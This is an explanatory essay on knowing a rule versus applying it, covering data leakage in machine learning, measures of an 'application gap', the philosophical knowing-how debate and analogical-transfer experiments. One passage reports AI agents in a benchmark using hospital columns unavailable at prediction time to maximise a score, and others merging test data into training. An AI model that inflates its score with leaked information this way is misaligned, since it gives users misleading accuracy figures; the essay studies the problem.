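# Knowing an Answer and Being Able to Use It

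## What it means to know an answer and to use it

Knowing a fact is different from being able to use it. A person or an AI system can give the right answer when asked and then do the opposite during real work. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have studied this difference, and a routine mistake in data analysis is a small example of it.

A colleague asks an analyst how to test a predictive model, a program that learns from past cases to predict new ones. The analyst correctly says to set aside part of the data as test data, build the model on the rest (the training data), and use the test data only at the end, to measure how often the finished model is right. The analyst then builds such a model from a table with 200 rows, one for each patient, and 10,000 columns of measurements. That is far too many columns, so the analyst keeps the 25 that track the outcome most closely, then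 splits the rows into training and test data and fits the model. The model predicts 76% of the test cases correctly.

The true accuracy is about 50%, no better than a coin toss. The patients are invented, but the numbers come from scikit-learn's *common pitfalls*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used machine-learning library. A short program there fills the columns and the outcome with random values, so nothing in the table can predict the outcome. But with 10,000 columns to choose from, the best 25 will each correlate with the outcome at more than 0.2 by chance. Those correlations are calculated over all 200 rows, including the ones the analyst later sets aside for the test, so the chosen columns also match the test outcomes. If the analyst splits the rows first and chooses columns using only the training rows, accuracy falls to 50%.

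This mistake is called data leakage, which means building a model with information that would not be available at prediction time. The manual says never to use test data to make choices about the model, but it also says this rule "is easy to miss in some cases". The analyst answered the colleague correctly, but choosing columns doesn't feel like using the test data.

An analyst can know the rule and break it without doing much harm, so whether they applied it and whether the failure mattered are separate questions. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared the AUC of clean and leaky versions of the same analyses. AUC is a score that runs from 50 for guessing to 100 for a perfect ranking. Choosing columns before the split, in tables that Sharma had padded with random columns, raised the score by 1.93 points on average. Putting all columns on a common scale before the split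 also lets the test data in, but it changed the score by about zero. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, likewise found almost no effect of scaling across 2,047 datasets, but found a gain of about 4 points when an analyst tries several models on the test data and reports the best. Choosing columns early did noticeable harm in Roth's experiments only where a table had many columns for its number of rows, which is why the manual's example, with fifty columns per row, shows such a large effect.

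The mistake is common among professionals. The survey *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) found errors affecting 329 papers across 17 fields, with leakage a problem in every field. Roth (2026) reports in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* that the count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, and writes, "The gap is not knowledge. It is enforcement." That is plausible, since the rule has been in the literature for more than a decade. But nobody asked the researchers behind those 648 papers to state the rule, so we can't tell from the count how many of them knew it.

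AI systems also cause data leakage. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A chatbot that explains data leakage on request is an example. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools, for example to run code, and sees the results. Given a table and a goal, it might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

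In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated hospital records and had them build models to predict which patients would die in hospital. Some columns held information that nobody has at admission, such as the length of the stay. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra used such columns in 10 of 10 runs when told only to maximise the score, but in 0 of 10 when told to predict at admission and use nothing later. A DeepSeek model gave the same result, while a run with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did not use them under either instruction. GPT-6-astra could evidently tell which columns came too late. However, its use of them in the first 10 runs is weaker evidence of a failure to use knowledge than it seems, because the first instruction didn't specify when the prediction had to be made.

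Most AI-written code doesn't leak either. In *ML2B* (2025), a test of AI-written machine-learning programs, an automatic check found possible real leakage in about 4% of 2,520 programs. The required format kept the prediction data out of the training function, which probably helped. *SemPipes* (2026) describes agents that often join training and test data before scaling columns or filling in missing values, perhaps because they copy code from online competitions. Roth measured the effect of scaling that way and found it mostly harmless. In a separate step, the agent in *MLE-STAR* (2025) prompts a language model to check the current code for leaks and correct any it finds. This step helps only if the model, when asked, can spot leaks it would otherwise let through.

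### Two kinds of knowledge, two kinds of test

The analyst's answer shows knowing-that, which is knowledge of a fact that can be stated in a sentence, such as that test data must stay apart from training data or that Paris is the capital of France. Knowing-how is knowledge shown by doing something well, such as riding a bicycle or building a model whose score holds up on new patients. Psychologists call the two declarative and procedural knowledge, and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous. It also applies fairly well to machines. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) classifies libraries of working code, which an agent can run again on similar tasks, as procedural knowledge.

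Recall on request means correctly stating a fact when asked for it, as the analyst did for the colleague. This takes more than having stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each, to test separately whether a language model has stored a fact and whether it can produce it. Without a chance to reason first, models failed to produce 25–33% of the facts. A model may therefore have stored a fact even if it answers wrongly, and a correct answer shows only that it can produce the fact when the question is worded that way.

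Researchers measure recall with knowledge benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One item might ask which rows an analyst may use to choose columns, with four options. Many such benchmarks contain some questions that need more than recall. To measure how many, *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks into four levels. At the lowest level, the remembered fact is itself the answer (61.1% of questions). At the second, the question describes a case and spells out how the fact applies to it (10.4%). At the third, the answerer must judge whether the case meets a rule's condition (12.0%), as the analyst should have done when choosing columns. At the highest, two or more rules compete and the answerer must decide which governs the case (16.4%).

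A practical benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers score by the result of the work, such as software that runs. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve published scientific models. A separate evaluator measures each result on test data that the working agent cannot reach, so the agent cannot use test scores to pick a model. Researchers need evidence to determine how well scores on knowledge benchmarks predict scores on practical ones.

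### The application gap

To put a number on the difference, take a set of items. Each item is one fact, with a question that asks for it and a task that needs it. The application gap is the share of failures on the task among the items where the person or model answered the question correctly:

application gap = 1 − P(applied correctly | stated correctly)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a model is tested on 100 items. It states the fact correctly on 90 of them and applies it correctly on 54 of those 90. On the 10 items where it gets the fact wrong, it still does the task correctly 3 times, by luck or by some method that doesn't require stating the fact.

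| | Applied | Not applied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated correctly | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Not stated correctly | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

The two raw scores are 90 and 57, a difference of 33 points, while the application gap is 36/90, or 40%. The raw difference is smaller because it subtracts the 3 tasks the model did without the fact from the 36 failures (36 − 3 = 33) and divides by all 100 items instead of the 90 where the model had the fact.

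The totals alone are not enough to calculate the 40% gap. With 90 statements and 57 applications correct, the two must overlap on between 47 and 57 items, so the gap could be anywhere from 37% to 48%. This range can be wider when scores are lower. If a model states 60 facts and completes 60 tasks, the raw difference is zero. The gap is also zero if they are the same 60 items, but it is 67% if only 20 of them coincide. Distinguishing these cases requires a paired test, which records both results for each item.

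When the questions and the tasks concern different facts, even those limits no longer apply. Kim and colleagues found this problem in existing benchmarks. Among questions that needed some application, accuracy fell from 88.5% at the easiest level to 60.0% at the hardest. The models may have failed to apply what they knew, or they may have known less, since 77.3% of the hardest questions also called for specialised professional knowledge, against 40.3% of the easiest. To separate the two explanations, Kim and colleagues listed the facts and rules behind an existing question and generated harder questions meant to need only those. When they left out the list, the share of new questions that required outside knowledge rose from 1.9% to 20.4%. They also discarded any new question that a weaker model got right, so the finished set is useful for comparing kinds of error but unreliable for estimating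 how often models fail in general.

Published figures rarely match the definition exactly, and the names vary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model describes the right method or algorithm but fails to carry it out. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a "knowledge-to-action gap" of 3.1% to 9.1% in cancer care, counting items where the model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision did not follow it. Those percentages are shares of all items, like the 36 in 100 in the table. The application gap would be larger because its denominator includes only the items where the reasoning named the right step.

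The choice of denominator can change a conclusion. *PaperGuide* (2026) tested small models on a game in which, at each step, the model calculates a score for each of three options and then picks one. The newly trained model calculated correctly on 16.5% of steps and also picked the right option on 8.3%, so its application gap, the share of correct calculations followed by a wrong choice, was about 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 13.7% and 5.7%, a gap of 58%. By this measure, the new model was better at turning a correct calculation into a correct choice. But the share of all steps with a correct calculation and a wrong choice was 8.2% for the new model and 8.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggests no improvement.

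Subtracting the rate of correct execution from the rate of correct principles can mislead by a wider margin. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) had a language model grade answers to problems about competing firms, marking separately whether each answer named the right principle and whether it carried the principle out. Without special prompting, OpenAI's older GPT-5-mini named the right principle in 10 of 27 answers (37.0%) and executed correctly in 5 (18.5%), a difference of 18.5 percentage points. The grader found a gap between the two in 8 answers (29.6%). If those 8 had the right principle and the wrong execution, only 2 of the 10 correct principles led to correct work, an application gap of 80%. Twenty-seven answers are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they show how far the two calculations can diverge.

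Pairing has limits. On four-option questions, a model that knows about 87 of 100 answers and guesses the rest will score about 90, and its three or so lucky guesses will count as knowledge it failed to use. The task may also require something besides the fact, such as error-free code. And the gap covers only the items on which the model passes the first test, which may be few. *Composition Collapse* (2026) scored a model on combining facts only where it had answered the question about each fact correctly. For one small model, with all the facts supplied in the prompt, 21.8% of cases qualified, and the model failed to combine the facts in 88.9% of those cases.

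### Where a known fact can get lost

An analyst who knows to split the data before doing anything else can still fail to apply that rule for several reasons. The analyst may not recall it, because nothing about choosing columns brings test data to mind. The analyst may recall it but not see that it covers this case, or may see that it does and go ahead anyway because a deadline is near and a score of 76% looks very good. Another analyst may follow the rule for the first ten versions of the model but not the eleventh. Someone who has read about splitting data but never practised it may get the order of the steps wrong in the code. The rule can also be passed on incompletely, as when a colleague who is told it remembers to split the data but not to do it first. The leaked score looks the same in all these cases, so testing for each failure takes a different experiment.

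## Whether knowing how reduces to knowing facts

An analyst who states the rule about test data and then breaks it may only lack another fact, for instance that choosing columns counts as using the test data. Once told this, the analyst stops making the mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether learning more facts could fix every failure of this kind. Intellectualists think that knowing how to do something is knowing some truth about it, so knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. Anti-intellectualists think knowing-how is something else, usually an ability or skill, and that no collection of known facts adds up to it. Practicalists think knowing-that is a kind of knowing-how.

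The modern dispute goes back to Gilbert Ryle's lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) and the book that followed it, *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In the lecture, Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. If playing well were a matter of knowing certain truths, the opponent would improve once told them. Ryle thought it obvious that no set of truths would be enough. Philosophers call this the sufficiency argument, because it aims to show that knowing-that is not sufficient for knowing-how.

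An intellectualist can answer that the opponent has only learned the words, as a schoolchild memorizes the multiplication table, and would play well by attending to the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle replied that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim then. Even a player who happened to think of it might not see that it suited the position, or might not know how to apply it. Adding a truth about when to apply the maxim doesn't help, since the player then has to apply that truth as well. Ryle thought it was no better to say that good players know the maxims implicitly, because someone could know them implicitly and still play stupidly.

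### The regress

Behind the chess example is a general argument. Ryle was attacking the doctrine that acting intelligently means first considering a truth about what to do and then doing it. Considering a truth is itself something that people do well or badly. If doing it well required an earlier act of considering, nobody could ever start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* lays out a version of the argument that runs roughly like this:

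1. Whenever someone does something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth. (This is intellectualism.)
3. To use knowledge of a truth, one must contemplate that truth.
4. Contemplating a truth is itself doing something.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette. By premise 1, the cook uses knowledge of how to make one, and by premise 2, this is knowledge of some truth, say that the pan must be hot before the eggs go in. By premise 3, the cook has to contemplate this truth. But contemplating it is also something the cook does, so the cook must know how to do that too, which means knowing and contemplating a further truth, and so on without end. The cook could therefore never make the omelette. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false, and Ryle thought it was premise 2.

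Intellectualists reject the other premises. Carl Ginet (1975) pointed out that someone leaving a room shows that they know the door will open if they turn the knob and push. They do this automatically, without putting that truth into words, even silently, so premise 3 is false. Premise 1 is also too strong, because a clumsy person who trips isn't using knowledge of how to tumble, though a clown who tumbles on purpose is. If premise 1 covers only intentional actions, the regress ends wherever someone contemplates a truth without intending to, as a driver might on seeing a red light and braking. Alva Noë objected that the driver's contemplation could be intentional but unconscious. Perhaps it could, but the regress requires every such contemplation to be intentional, and it's hard to see why it would be.

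Most philosophers think Ginet's reply works, but Ginet concedes a good deal to Ryle. Ryle wrote that good chess players follow tactical principles without thinking of them, which is very close to Ginet's point about the door. Some scholars think Ryle wanted to prove no more than that.

Another version of the argument is about using knowledge instead of contemplating it. It replaces premise 3 with the claim that to use knowledge of a truth, one must also use separate knowledge of how to use it. The cook no longer has to contemplate anything, but to use the fact about the pan, the cook must know how to use it. If intellectualism is true, that means knowing another fact, which the cook must also know how to use.

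Intellectualists answer that using a fact may be more like a reflex than an action, in which case it takes no know-how. They also say that knowing a fact, such as that the pan must be hot, already includes some readiness to act on it. Jason Stanley adds that the argument would count equally against Ryle's position, because if using a fact takes know-how, then using know-how should take further know-how.

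Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, answers Stanley by arguing that a skill is a disposition, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way. A disposition needs no intermediate step between its trigger and the response, just as a string needs none to sound middle C when something strikes it. Weatherson allows that knowledge of a fact could also work this way, but thinks that in practice it seldom does. People know far more than they can consider at once, and they need skill to pick out what matters.

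Ryle took another regress from Lewis Carroll, who published it in 1895 as a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. In Ryle's version, a student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. For example, the premises might be "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining". The teacher adds that if both of those are true, the match is off. The student accepts this but still doesn't conclude that the match is off. The teacher then adds that if all three statements are true, the match is off, and the student accepts that too. However many such statements the student accepts, the student still has to draw the conclusion from them. For Ryle, then, knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something.

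This regress is harder to escape than the cook's because it doesn't depend on what people contemplate. Stanley replies that the student can't understand the word "if", since understanding it involves being ready to draw such conclusions. That reply rests on a controversial theory of meaning, whose critics include Timothy Williamson, Stanley's co-author on the best-known defence of intellectualism.

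Carlotta Pavese (2016), another intellectualist, concedes more in *Featured Philosop-her*, agreeing that following a rule can't consist in accepting it as one more premise. Pavese proposes that a rule of inference resembles a procedure: add the premises to what you already take for granted, then check whether the conclusion follows. The student has accepted many statements but never run the check. Pavese also thinks it explains nothing to say that competent reasoners are just disposed to draw the conclusion, because a rule can only guide people who represent it in some way.

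Weatherson thinks philosophers gave up on the regress argument too early. Stanley's defence assumes that calling up a piece of knowledge is automatic, and so can go well or badly but can't be intelligent or stupid. Weatherson doubts this, because forgetting a friend's birthday is both automatic and stupid. In another example, Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. They both know that Jill is a good host, that she has invited their colleague Jack, and that parties with Jack rarely go well. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and says yes. It was smart of her to think about where Jack was, and it would have been stupid to stop and consider an alien invasion. If every intelligent act requires first bringing the relevant knowledge to mind, and doing that is itself an intelligent act, then other knowledge has to be brought to mind before it, and so on without end.

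One way to stop the regress is to say that remembering about Jack is only evidence of know-how, as rings are evidence of a tree's age, and that the know-how doesn't guide the remembering. But this doesn't explain why Suzy thought of Jack when someone else with the same knowledge might not have.

An intellectualist could explain it by saying that Suzy knows what is relevant to what, and that this knowledge directly guides her thinking. Weatherson replies with examples of two ordinary people who have such knowledge but can't use it. Alice knows that money already spent on video equipment is no reason to keep it, but she can't stop thinking about the money, so her decision takes much longer than it should. Bob is stuck on a puzzle about functions on the rational numbers, the numbers that can be written as fractions. He knows that such puzzles often become easier when rewritten in terms of pairs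 of whole numbers. If someone asked him whether that might help, he would immediately say yes, and it would feel like remembering. But nobody asks, the idea never occurs to him, and he never solves the puzzle.

Bob's case shows that the skill of bringing a fact to mind is different from knowing that the fact is relevant. Weatherson is careful not to claim more. Students like Bob acquire the skill partly by learning a lot of mathematical facts, and when we say someone "knows how" to do something, we may still often be saying that they know a fact.

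### Knowing a way to swim

The best-known argument for intellectualism, from Stanley and Williamson (2001), starts from the claim that "knows how" works grammatically like "knows where" and "knows when". In an example from *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker 2024), if Sam knows where to see a film, then Sam knows an answer to the question of where to see one, such as that there is one on at the Music Box Theater. Likewise, if Tiffany knows how to make an espresso, then there is some way of making one that she knows to be a way for her to do it. She doesn't have to be able to describe it, and it is enough for her to know "this is a way". That weakens the chess example a little, since the clever player could only pass on truths that can be put into words, and the one that matters might not be among them.

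Some critics of intellectualism point to other languages. Italian has both *sa nuotare* (literally "knows to swim") and *sa come nuotare* ("knows how to swim"), and some people say the longer phrase can be true of a person who can't swim, while the shorter one is false. Russian has a separate verb for practical know-how that never takes a "how" question or a "that" clause. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, replies that "knows how to swim" already has two meanings in English. It can mean knowing how people in general could swim or knowing how one could swim oneself, and intellectualism is only about the second meaning. So the foreign examples may only show that some languages mark a difference English leaves to context. But Pavese doesn't think the best case for intellectualism is linguistic.

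The bigger problem for Stanley and Williamson's account is that its condition for knowing how is too easy to meet. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes the instructor, and so knows that this is a way for them to swim. On this account, the beginner then knows how to swim, even though they would drown in deep water.

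Stanley later suggested that the problem is the word "could". On his reading, the instructor means that the beginner could swim like that after training, whereas knowing how requires knowing a way to swim in one's present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with a case it credits to Ephraim Glick. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her, correctly, that this is how she can swim in her present state. She now knows the fact that Stanley requires, but she would still drown in deep water.

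Stanley and Williamson's original answer was that the beginner knows the right truth in the wrong way. Philosophers call a way of thinking about something a mode of presentation. Suppose John looks into a mirror, which he mistakes for a window, and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. He doesn't realize that he is the man. He believes that that man's trousers are on fire but not that his own are, although on Stanley and Williamson's view the two thoughts concern the same fact. He thinks of the fact under one mode of presentation ("that man") but not yet under another ("me"). Similarly, the beginner thinks of a way of swimming as "that way", while a swimmer thinks of the same way under what Stanley and Williamson call a practical mode of presentation. On their account, knowing how to swim means knowing the truth under the practical mode.

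This raises the question of what makes a mode of presentation practical. John Koethe (2002) suspected that the only answer was "knowing how to do the thing", in which case intellectualists have assumed what they set out to explain. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick thinks this charge doesn't succeed as it stands but raises related ones. A pianist playing a difficult passage can think of the finger movements as "these movements", while a listener thinks of them as "those movements". It isn't clear why the pianist's thought is practical and not just a thought from a different position. Feeling one's own body move can't be the answer, because people who have lost that feeling can still learn to do things, and doing a calculation doesn't involve it. Remembering what the action feels like can't be the answer either, because someone who hasn't wiggled their ears for years may have forgotten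 the feeling and still know how.

Glick's more serious worry is that the pianist may be able to think of the movements in this special way only because the pianist already knows how to play the passage. Intellectualists need the explanation to go the other way, with the special thought making up part of the know-how, and Glick finds no argument for this in their work.

In *Practical Senses*, Pavese (2015) uses computer programs as a model to try to define the practical way of thinking precisely. Take a simple calculator that can add and count but can't multiply. It can't follow the instruction "multiply 6 by 4", but it can follow "start at 0 and add 6, four times". Both instructions specify the same result, but only the second breaks the task into operations the calculator can already carry out, joined in ways it can already handle. Pavese proposes that a person thinks of a task practically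 when they represent it like this. A swimmer represents the stroke through instructions they can execute. A beginner who thinks of the stroke only as "that way" picks out the same stroke but doesn't break it down into anything they can do.

The model explains how complex skills are built from simpler ones, which Ryle's dispositions don't obviously explain. A cook who can chop, fry and stir can combine these skills to make a new dish. Instructions can be combined too, and Pavese argues that nobody has shown how dispositions could be. Ellen Fridland and other critics object that the model is too intellectual to explain movement, because the brain controls the limbs through representations that don't involve concepts. Pavese has since proposed practical representations of that sort too.

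Pavese has made practical modes of presentation much less mysterious, but an anti-intellectualist can accept most of the model. The instructions end in operations that the person can simply perform, and the ability to perform them looks like the sort of thing Ryle had in mind. Pavese replies that such abilities are not enough for know-how. Suppose that making swimming movements is a way to escape an avalanche. A swimmer caught in one who doesn't know this can make the movements but can't escape intentionally, and so lacks know-how in the ordinary sense. On this view, knowing how requires both the executable instructions and knowledge of what they are for.

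### Ability, and knowledge as ability

On Pavese's model, anyone who knows how to do something is able to do it. Most intellectualists deny this. Their favourite example is Pat, a ski instructor of twenty years who teaches complex stunts that he has never been able to do. Some of his students have won international medals. Bengson, Moffett and Wright (2009) described Pat to 190 people, and 81% judged both that he knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them. This seems to count against anti-intellectualists, who tend to say that know-how is a kind of ability.

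Barker argues that Pat's case is no better for Stanley and Williamson. On their account, Pat knows how to do a stunt only if he knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for him to do it, and knows this under a practical mode of presentation. But Pat is a good instructor because he knows how his students could do the stunts. If he can't do them because his skis are broken, he still has the ability and lacks only the equipment. If he can't do them because of severe arthritis, there is no way for him to do them, so there is nothing of the required kind for him to know. The 81% who said Pat knows how probably meant that he knows how one does the stunt. Barker knows in the same sense how one makes espresso on a professional machine, but says nobody should trust her with one. She concludes that both sides should accept that knowing how requires being able, and should argue instead about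 whether being able is enough. The case of the swimmer in the avalanche suggests that being able is not enough.

Ryle had used a similar teacher to argue for the opposite conclusion. He wrote that someone might know the general truths about cooking or driving well enough to teach them and still perform stupidly. He also listed abilities, such as putting things into words, that someone needs to give advice but not to act well. So for Ryle, the good instructor who performs badly has knowing-that and knows how to teach, but lacks knowing-how for the activity itself. The survey doesn't refute this if Barker is right that the people who said Pat knows how to do the stunts meant only that he knows how one does them.

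Ryle also argued that knowing-that depends on knowing-how. Someone might memorise a list of road distances and be able to recite the one from Oxford to Henley, but be unable to work out how far Oxford is from Nettlebed, a village on the way, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley. Ryle said that such a person no longer really knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. He compared the way they have this fact to the way a museum has its exhibits, and said that knowing a fact properly means being able to use it, as a workshop uses its tools.

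Practicalists go further, and hold that knowing a fact is itself a kind of know-how. In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington argue that it consists in knowing how to represent the fact, base the representation on the fact itself, store the representation, and use it to guide action when needed. Their evidence comes from neuroscience. The brain builds internal models of the body and its surroundings, and when researchers disrupt the relevant states, for example by magnetic stimulation, people get worse at dealing with the things those states represent.

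This evidence doesn't settle which kind of knowledge is basic, because an intellectualist who thinks that knowledge is active from the start can accept all of it. Piccinini and Hetherington also confine their argument to the everyday knowledge that most animals have, and leave scientific theories and mathematics for later. Their argument therefore doesn't yet cover much of what people learn from books, including rules of statistics.

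Julia Tanney thinks much of this debate is not about Ryle's question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Tanney argues that Ryle used the two phrases in a technical sense. By "knowing-that" he meant considering a recipe or other instruction to guide one's actions, and by "knowing-how" he meant acting intelligently without doing so. He wasn't describing two types of mental state. In Tanney's example, a puppy knows how to sit on command and knows that he should sit on command, and in ordinary English these amount to the same thing. Nobody concludes that the puppy has two kinds of knowledge or has grasped a proposition. Tanney also thinks modern intellectualists face the regress again. If swimming well depends on grasping a truth under the right mode of presentation, we can ask what makes someone grasp it correctly.

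Ryle's lecture supports part of this reading. He insisted that doing something intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, without an extra mental act, just as a tidy room doesn't contain an extra piece of furniture. But he also called the distinction between knowing-how and knowing-that "quite familiar to all of us" and set out to prove that the first can't be defined in terms of the second, so philosophers had reason to think he was talking about ordinary knowledge.

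### What the bad player lacks

All of these philosophers can accept that someone like Ryle's chess player can state every relevant truth and still perform badly. On Ryle's explanation, which is the simplest, the player lacks an ability, so there is nothing left to tell them and only practice with correction will help.

Stanley and Williamson must say that the player still lacks knowledge of some truth. Either the player doesn't know of any way of playing well that it is a way for them to play, or they know this only as the beginner knows of a way to swim, by pointing at someone else. Stanley and Williamson can recommend the same practice as Ryle, but they must describe the result as coming to know a truth in a new way. Pavese can be more specific about what is wrong. A maxim such as "control the centre" may not break down, for this player, into moves they can find. Or the player may be able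 to find the moves but not know that they are a way of controlling the centre.

Practicalists hold that knowing a fact includes being able to use it, so they have to say that the player knows less chess than reciting the maxims suggests. That is awkward if the player can use the maxims to answer questions and criticise other people's games, because practicalists then have to say how much use is enough for knowledge.

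Weatherson proposes that the player may know the maxim and know that it is relevant, but lack the skill of thinking of it during the game. In that case, a very small prompt can be enough to fix a single failure. If a friend asked Bob whether whole numbers might help, he would say yes and could start on the easier puzzle.

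## Why a fact that can be recalled is often not retrieved when needed

In Weatherson's example, Bob needed only a friend's question to get started on his puzzle. The question would have been a cue, anything in a situation that brings a stored fact to mind. Someone who can't think of the capital of Australia may remember it at once when told it starts with C.

Test questions contain many cues, because whoever writes a question has to say what it is about. "Which rows may an analyst use to choose columns?" includes the rows, the columns and the choice, and implies that there is a rule. An analyst working with a table of 10,000 columns gets none of these cues. The table contains no reference to test data and no sign of when the rule starts to matter, so the analyst has to think of the rule unprompted. To measure how often people do this, researchers have to teach them something, check that they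 still remember it, and then watch whether they use it without a reminder.

### The general and the tumour

The best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must use rays to destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour without destroying healthy tissue. A strong ray would destroy both the tumour and the tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One answer, which Gick and Holyoak called the dispersion solution, is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides at once, so that they add up only where they meet. In Experiment II, only 4 of 50 students (8%) thought of it without help.

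Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads run to it from every side, but the dictator inside has mined them so that only small groups of soldiers can cross safely. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time. The instructions told these students that the story might give them some hints, and they could look back at it at any time. Of these students, 76% produced the dispersion solution, in full or in part.

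The story helped less when the general's problem was different. Another group read about a general who sends his troops down the same roads in the same way, but for a parade that the whole country can see. Only 49% of that group found the dispersion solution. Reading about the attack also led students to offer fewer other ideas (1.17 each, against 2.12 for students who read nothing).

Those students all knew where to look for help. In Experiment IV, 27 students memorised three stories, including the one about the general, for a memory test, with three minutes to study each story and up to fifteen to write it out. After a short break, they tried the tumour problem. The instructions told twelve of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which one, and 11 of the 12 (92%) found the solution. The other fifteen were not told this, and only 3 (20%) found it. Two of those three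 gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so probably only one student in fifteen noticed the connection and used it.

Forgetting doesn't explain the difference. Of the 43 statements into which Gick and Holyoak divided the general's story, students with the hint had written down 32 on average, and those without it 34. All 27 students remembered that the roads spread out from the fortress like spokes, the detail that readers in the other experiments often said had helped them. But 12 of the 15 students without the hint said it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories.

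Experiment V dropped the two irrelevant stories. Seventeen students learned the general's story and then tried the tumour problem, and 41% solved it without a hint. Another twenty worked on the problem for ten minutes, read and recalled the story, and then went back to the problem. Although these students had the unsolved problem in mind while reading the answer to it, only 35% then solved it without a hint. Across both groups, 28 of the 37 students found the solution, 12 of them only after the experimenters told them to use the story. This is close to the paired test needed to show an application gap, because the same students tried the problem with and without the hint.

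The hint narrows the search without adding any information about rays or armies. A student who knows that one of three stories will help can try each in turn. Gick and Holyoak point out that nobody could do this in everyday life, where almost anything a person remembers might be useful. Like the hint, an exam question narrows the search.

Gick and Holyoak used a single puzzle and small groups, and they warned against generalising too far. Their success rates without a hint may also be too high, because students who read a story and then get a puzzle in the same session might well guess that the two are related. In ordinary work, nobody presents the useful information just before the problem.

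### Inert knowledge

Teachers complained about this problem long before anyone measured it. In an essay on education printed in The New Republic in April 1929, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead warned against "inert ideas", which a child takes in but never uses, tests or combines with other ideas. He wrote that a teacher can always make a class learn a textbook, after which the child can solve a quadratic equation, but he asked what the point of that was. He called keeping knowledge alive the central problem of all education.

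Whitehead strongly disagreed with the usual defence, that school sharpens the mind first and people use it later. He wanted schools to teach a few important ideas and have children use them straight away, in as many combinations as possible. He also attacked examinations set by outsiders, because students can prepare by memorising answers to likely questions. He had no data, but his complaint fits the experiments well. A student who prepares this way has practised recalling each fact from the wording of a question, and may never see that wording again.

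Renkl (1996), in *Inert Knowledge*, sorted psychologists' explanations into three types. In meta-process explanations, the problem is how people manage their knowledge. They have it in a usable form but don't stop to ask whether they already know something relevant. In structure-deficit explanations, the problem is the form of the knowledge itself. For example, a student who remembers the general's story as a story about war has nothing stored under "delivering a large force without damaging what lies in the way". According to situatedness explanations, knowledge is bound to the context in which people learned it and isn't something they carry from place to place.

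These explanations lead to different predictions. If people only manage their knowledge badly, telling them to look for something relevant should be enough, as it was for 11 of the 12 students with the hint. If the problem is the form in which knowledge is stored, people who store the story differently should use it more often without a hint. If knowledge is bound to its context, a change of setting should make people much less likely to use it, perhaps even with a hint.

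### What helps people make the connection

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested this with the tumour problem. Transfer means using what one learned in one setting to solve a problem in another. In the first experiment, students read about the general and about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water on it at once. Of the students who then wrote down how the two stories were alike, 47% solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 16% of those who had only read and summarised the stories.

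After a hint, the totals were 68% and 74%, so students who hadn't compared the stories were about as able to use them once someone told them to. Comparing mainly made students more likely to think of the stories without a hint, as a structure-deficit explanation predicts. But each group had only 19 students, and the extra effort of comparing may have helped by itself.

The benefit disappeared after an interruption. In the second experiment, students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for what they believed was an unrelated study before they saw the tumour problem. Only about 10% then solved it without a hint, whether or not they had compared the stories, which is about the same rate as for students who have never read such a story. The rate was similar when the delay was a week. A hint raised the total to 65% after half an hour and 42% after a week.

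Most of the drop in students' use of the stories therefore came from the change of setting, not the passing of time. This gives some support to the situatedness view, but not to a strong version of it, because many students could use the stories in the new setting after one sentence from an experimenter. The result also supports the worry about Gick and Holyoak's rates. Some of their students probably connected the story with the problem because one came right after the other.

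Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got students to transfer the solution across the interruption. They changed one sentence of the problem so that it described the rays reaching the tumour "all at once", as the soldiers and the water do in the stories. They also replaced the open request to compare the stories with detailed questions about goals, obstacles and methods, including why the soldiers had to arrive at the same time, and added a third example, about an aquarium. Without a hint, 10% of students found the solution with only the new sentence, 18% with only the detailed questions and third example, and 53% with all the changes.

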